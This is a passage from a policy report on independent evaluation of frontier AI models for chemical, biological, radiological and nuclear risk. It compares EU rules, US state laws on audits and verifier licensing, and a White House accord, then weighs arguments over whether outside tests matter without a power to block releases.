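The partly captured evaluator reveals more than twice as many flaws as the outsider. The public would do better with the outsider only if the partly captured evaluator suppressed more than 70% of what it found. But readers may mistake its clean report for a fully honest one and believe the remaining risk is 11% when it is 20%.

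In CBRN assessment, readers can't easily check whether an embedded evaluator has become too lenient, because much of the evidence is too hazardous to publish. The same problem arises outside biology. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that when METR published an analysis of the pace of Anthropic's research in November, under an arrangement separate from the embedded work, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help others speed up too.

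Evaluators can limit the harm from redactions by saying whether the removed material affects their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the four participating companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. For biological findings, a government body with the right clearance could read the full version and confirm such a statement. Evaluators could also rotate their embedded staff every few months and have colleagues who have never worked inside the company review the draft before the company sees it.

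## What the law requires

METR's access to Anthropic and SecureBio's access to OpenAI depend on the companies' consent. A law could make such access compulsory, but the laws passed so far mostly require developers to assess CBRN risk themselves and publish a summary. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of models. Illinois will require outside audits of developers' procedures from 2028, but not of their models.

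| Rule | Must the developer assess CBRN risk? | What must an outsider do? | Who chooses the outsider? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, among systemic risks | Nothing | The Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission can restrict or recall the model and fine the developer |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, by name | Evaluate the model, with two exceptions | Developer | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |
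| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes, under its own framework | Nothing | Developer, if it uses one | Developer must follow its own framework or risk a fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, under its own framework | Audit compliance every year from 2028 | Developer | Same as California and New York |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Nothing | Whoever orders the audit | A court can consider the audit as evidence |
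| White House accord | Only a promise to monitor capabilities | Assess safety practices | Presumably the developer | No legal consequence |

### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

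Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. The Code lists CBRN as one of four risks that need particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers who sign the Code have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise, then test for that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets them use less than state-of-the-art methods only if those methods can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which few CBRN assessments could do.

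Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions, which apply when the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or couldn't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Code's examples of adequate access include access to the model's written reasoning, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's internal activations. Charnock and colleagues put access to internal workings in their highest level, so the Code, as written, provides for more access than most evaluators currently get.

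The AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, as NPR reported. Signatories to the Code have committed themselves to outside evaluation, but the Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. A developer can therefore lawfully do without outside evaluators, but it then has to defend that choice to a regulator.

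Both exceptions could prove broad. Qualified evaluators are so few that a developer offering four days' access at short notice might truthfully report that nobody suitable was available. The breadth of this exception depends largely on how strictly the Commission interprets "reasonable efforts". Developers can establish comparable safety partly through benchmark scores, so a mistake in assessing the older model could carry over to the new one, as it could in Anthropic's comparisons with its own stronger models.

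An early draft of the Code was a little firmer about government involvement. It included a call for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the Commission's AI Office, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

If a test goes badly, a signatory may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself, but the Commission has powers under the Act that no American state has. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so it would often be acting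 on a model that people were already using.

### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

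The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must manage "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or over $1 billion in damage.

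The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, unless the source is another AI model of this kind. In effect, Illinois's baseline is a world without these models, and it doesn't change as new ones are released. A developer therefore can't use a trial like Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 to dismiss a risk just because an existing open-weight model already gives the same information.

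Developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose the capability thresholds in it. When they release a model, they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of outside involvement. A developer could report that no outsider had tested the model and still comply, unless its framework had promised outside testing.

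A developer can be fined for breaking its published framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, doing so anyway is illegal. But the developer can change the framework, and the Illinois law doesn't stop it from loosening a threshold shortly before a release. The developer has 30 days to publish a major change and the reasons for it.

Illinois's fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier invented example, delaying a release would cost a company $300 million, so even the higher fine would be 1% of what the company saved by going ahead. The EU, by contrast, could fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, twice the cost of the delay.

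### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois has to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to test any model. A developer that fully follows a weak framework could get a clean report.

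Even so, the audit could reveal some of the problems that outside testers can't see. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a system card against that rule, an auditor could ask how many times the team reran a test or which results it left out. The company can require the auditor to read the records on company premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits are reasonable for hazardous biological material, but they slow a thorough audit.

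The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means only shares or ownership, a consultancy that sells the developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic, might still qualify as its auditor.

The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive only a redacted copy. This is a strange choice for CBRN risk, because the hazardous details are the most likely to be removed, and a government official with the right clearance could benefit from reading them.

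An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue if it reveals a violation, but the law doesn't give any official the power to delay a release.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia announced an accord. NPR took it as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

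A company could keep this promise by commissioning either a month of biological testing or a short review of its paperwork. The accord covers every company that signed it, while the EU's duty to use outside evaluators covers only those that signed the Code. However, a company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment. Illinois has left room for a stronger requirement. Developers will be able to comply by following an equivalent federal law on reporting serious incidents, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

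### Licensed verification organisations

The government could also license private bodies to check AI developers. Officials would decide how competent and independent a verifier must be and could withdraw its licence, while the verifier would choose the tests. The government would then not need to hire a large technical staff or write tests into law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the non-profit behind much of the campaign for this approach, as the source of that bill.

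Fathom compares such verifiers to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark on a toaster shows buyers that it has been independently tested. It acknowledges that the comparison is limited because a toaster generally behaves the same way from day to day, while a frequently updated AI system may not.

California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. The law does not require developers to use a licensed verifier.

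A companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts these audits must be registered with the state, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't assess their own work, so an organisation like SecureBio couldn't audit controls it had helped a developer build. They must also turn down an audit if they have any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This test is broader than the one in Illinois, and Accenture would find it harder to pass if it audited Anthropic.

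Auditors must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Supporters see both laws as preparation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405*, says the registry would help identify reliable auditors if a future law required audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

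### Objections to licensing

If developers can choose and pay their own verifier from several licensed ones, verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. SB 813 lets the company being assessed pay its verifier at market rates, and the Illinois audit works in much the same way. Both resemble Gujarat's old pollution audits. Both ban payment that depends on the audit's results, but auditors still want to be hired again.

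The state could copy Gujarat's repeat checks, which would suit compliance audits because a second auditor can read the same records. If officials repeated a random 20% of audits each year, a firm that produced one misleading report a year would have a 67% chance of being checked at least once in five years (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). This would cost little because so few companies are large enough to need an audit.

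**Legal protection for weak checks.** An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill later dropped both this presumption and a requirement that certifiers have a plan for CBRN threats.

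The presumption could have rewarded superficial certification. Suppose a certificate lowers a company's chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit from 50% to 20%. If someone sues, the certificate saves the company an expected $3 billion however carefully the certifier looked, so the company might as well choose the least demanding certifier. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, which lets a court weigh an audit by how careful it was. But it also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit than the presumption would have. For CBRN misuse, the choice between the two rules may matter little, since investigators may never be able to link an attack to a particular model.

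Models reached perfect scores on part of ABC-Bench so quickly that a test written into law in 2026 could be useless by the time the law takes effect. Licensing deals with this fairly well because the verifier can change its methods without new legislation, and California's agency has to review its criteria regularly. Annual audits can also lag behind new models. OpenAI released several major models in 2026, so a yearly audit would come after most of the decisions it examined.

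The same flexibility makes it harder to tell a better test from an easier one. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued, in testimony reported by Citizen Portal, that a registry would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality" while the field lacked objective standards. Her organisation represents businesses that would rather avoid regulation, but Fathom's own experts also describe a field without hard standards. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised standards where these are available, but very few exist for biological uplift. The lack of standards is a good reason to write them quickly, but a weaker reason to have no registry, because without a registry the state can't remove a bad auditor from the market.

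### Whether testing matters without the power to stop a release

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* that outside evaluations have been worse than useless. They can prevent harm only if someone acts on an alarming result, and the adviser knows of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. The adviser also argues that testing takes people and money that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws, and that it gives companies credibility.

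The adviser's other main complaint is that a company can release a model unless evaluators find evidence of danger. Instead, the adviser thinks the company should have to prove that the model is safe, especially as Britain's AI Security Institute accepts that its own tests can't show that a system is safe.

Commenters on the essay replied that a law against releasing dangerous models would need someone able to identify such models. If competent evaluators already exist, legislators only have to make their work compulsory. One commenter added that evaluators had helped bring about the existing laws, and compared the situation with American drug regulation, which gained its strongest powers in 1962 after decades of weaker rules.

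The adviser is right that no outside evaluator can stop a release, and the American state laws don't change this. But a warning can still prompt changes to a model, as SecureBio's did when OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. Published results can also help people who have no say over the release, such as health officials who need to prepare for an outbreak. Testing doesn't have to favour the company, because a law could put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy did for Claude Opus 4.

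How much a veto would add depends on what companies do without one. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious CBRN problem and outside tests find six. If developers would voluntarily fix four, a regulator with a veto could stop the other two from being released. But if developers feared the veto and gave evaluators less access, the tests might find only four, and the veto would prevent no more dangerous releases than voluntary fixes would have. A legislature that creates a veto should therefore also give evaluators a legal right to adequate access.

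False alarms are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, 23% of the models the test flagged were harmless. Permanently banning models on such evidence would be hard to justify. A regulator could instead have the power to delay a release for a few weeks while a second team investigated. If the alarm proved false, the delay would harm the developer much less than a ban.

The case for a power of this kind is strongest for open-weight models, because not even the European Commission can recall copies that people have already downloaded.
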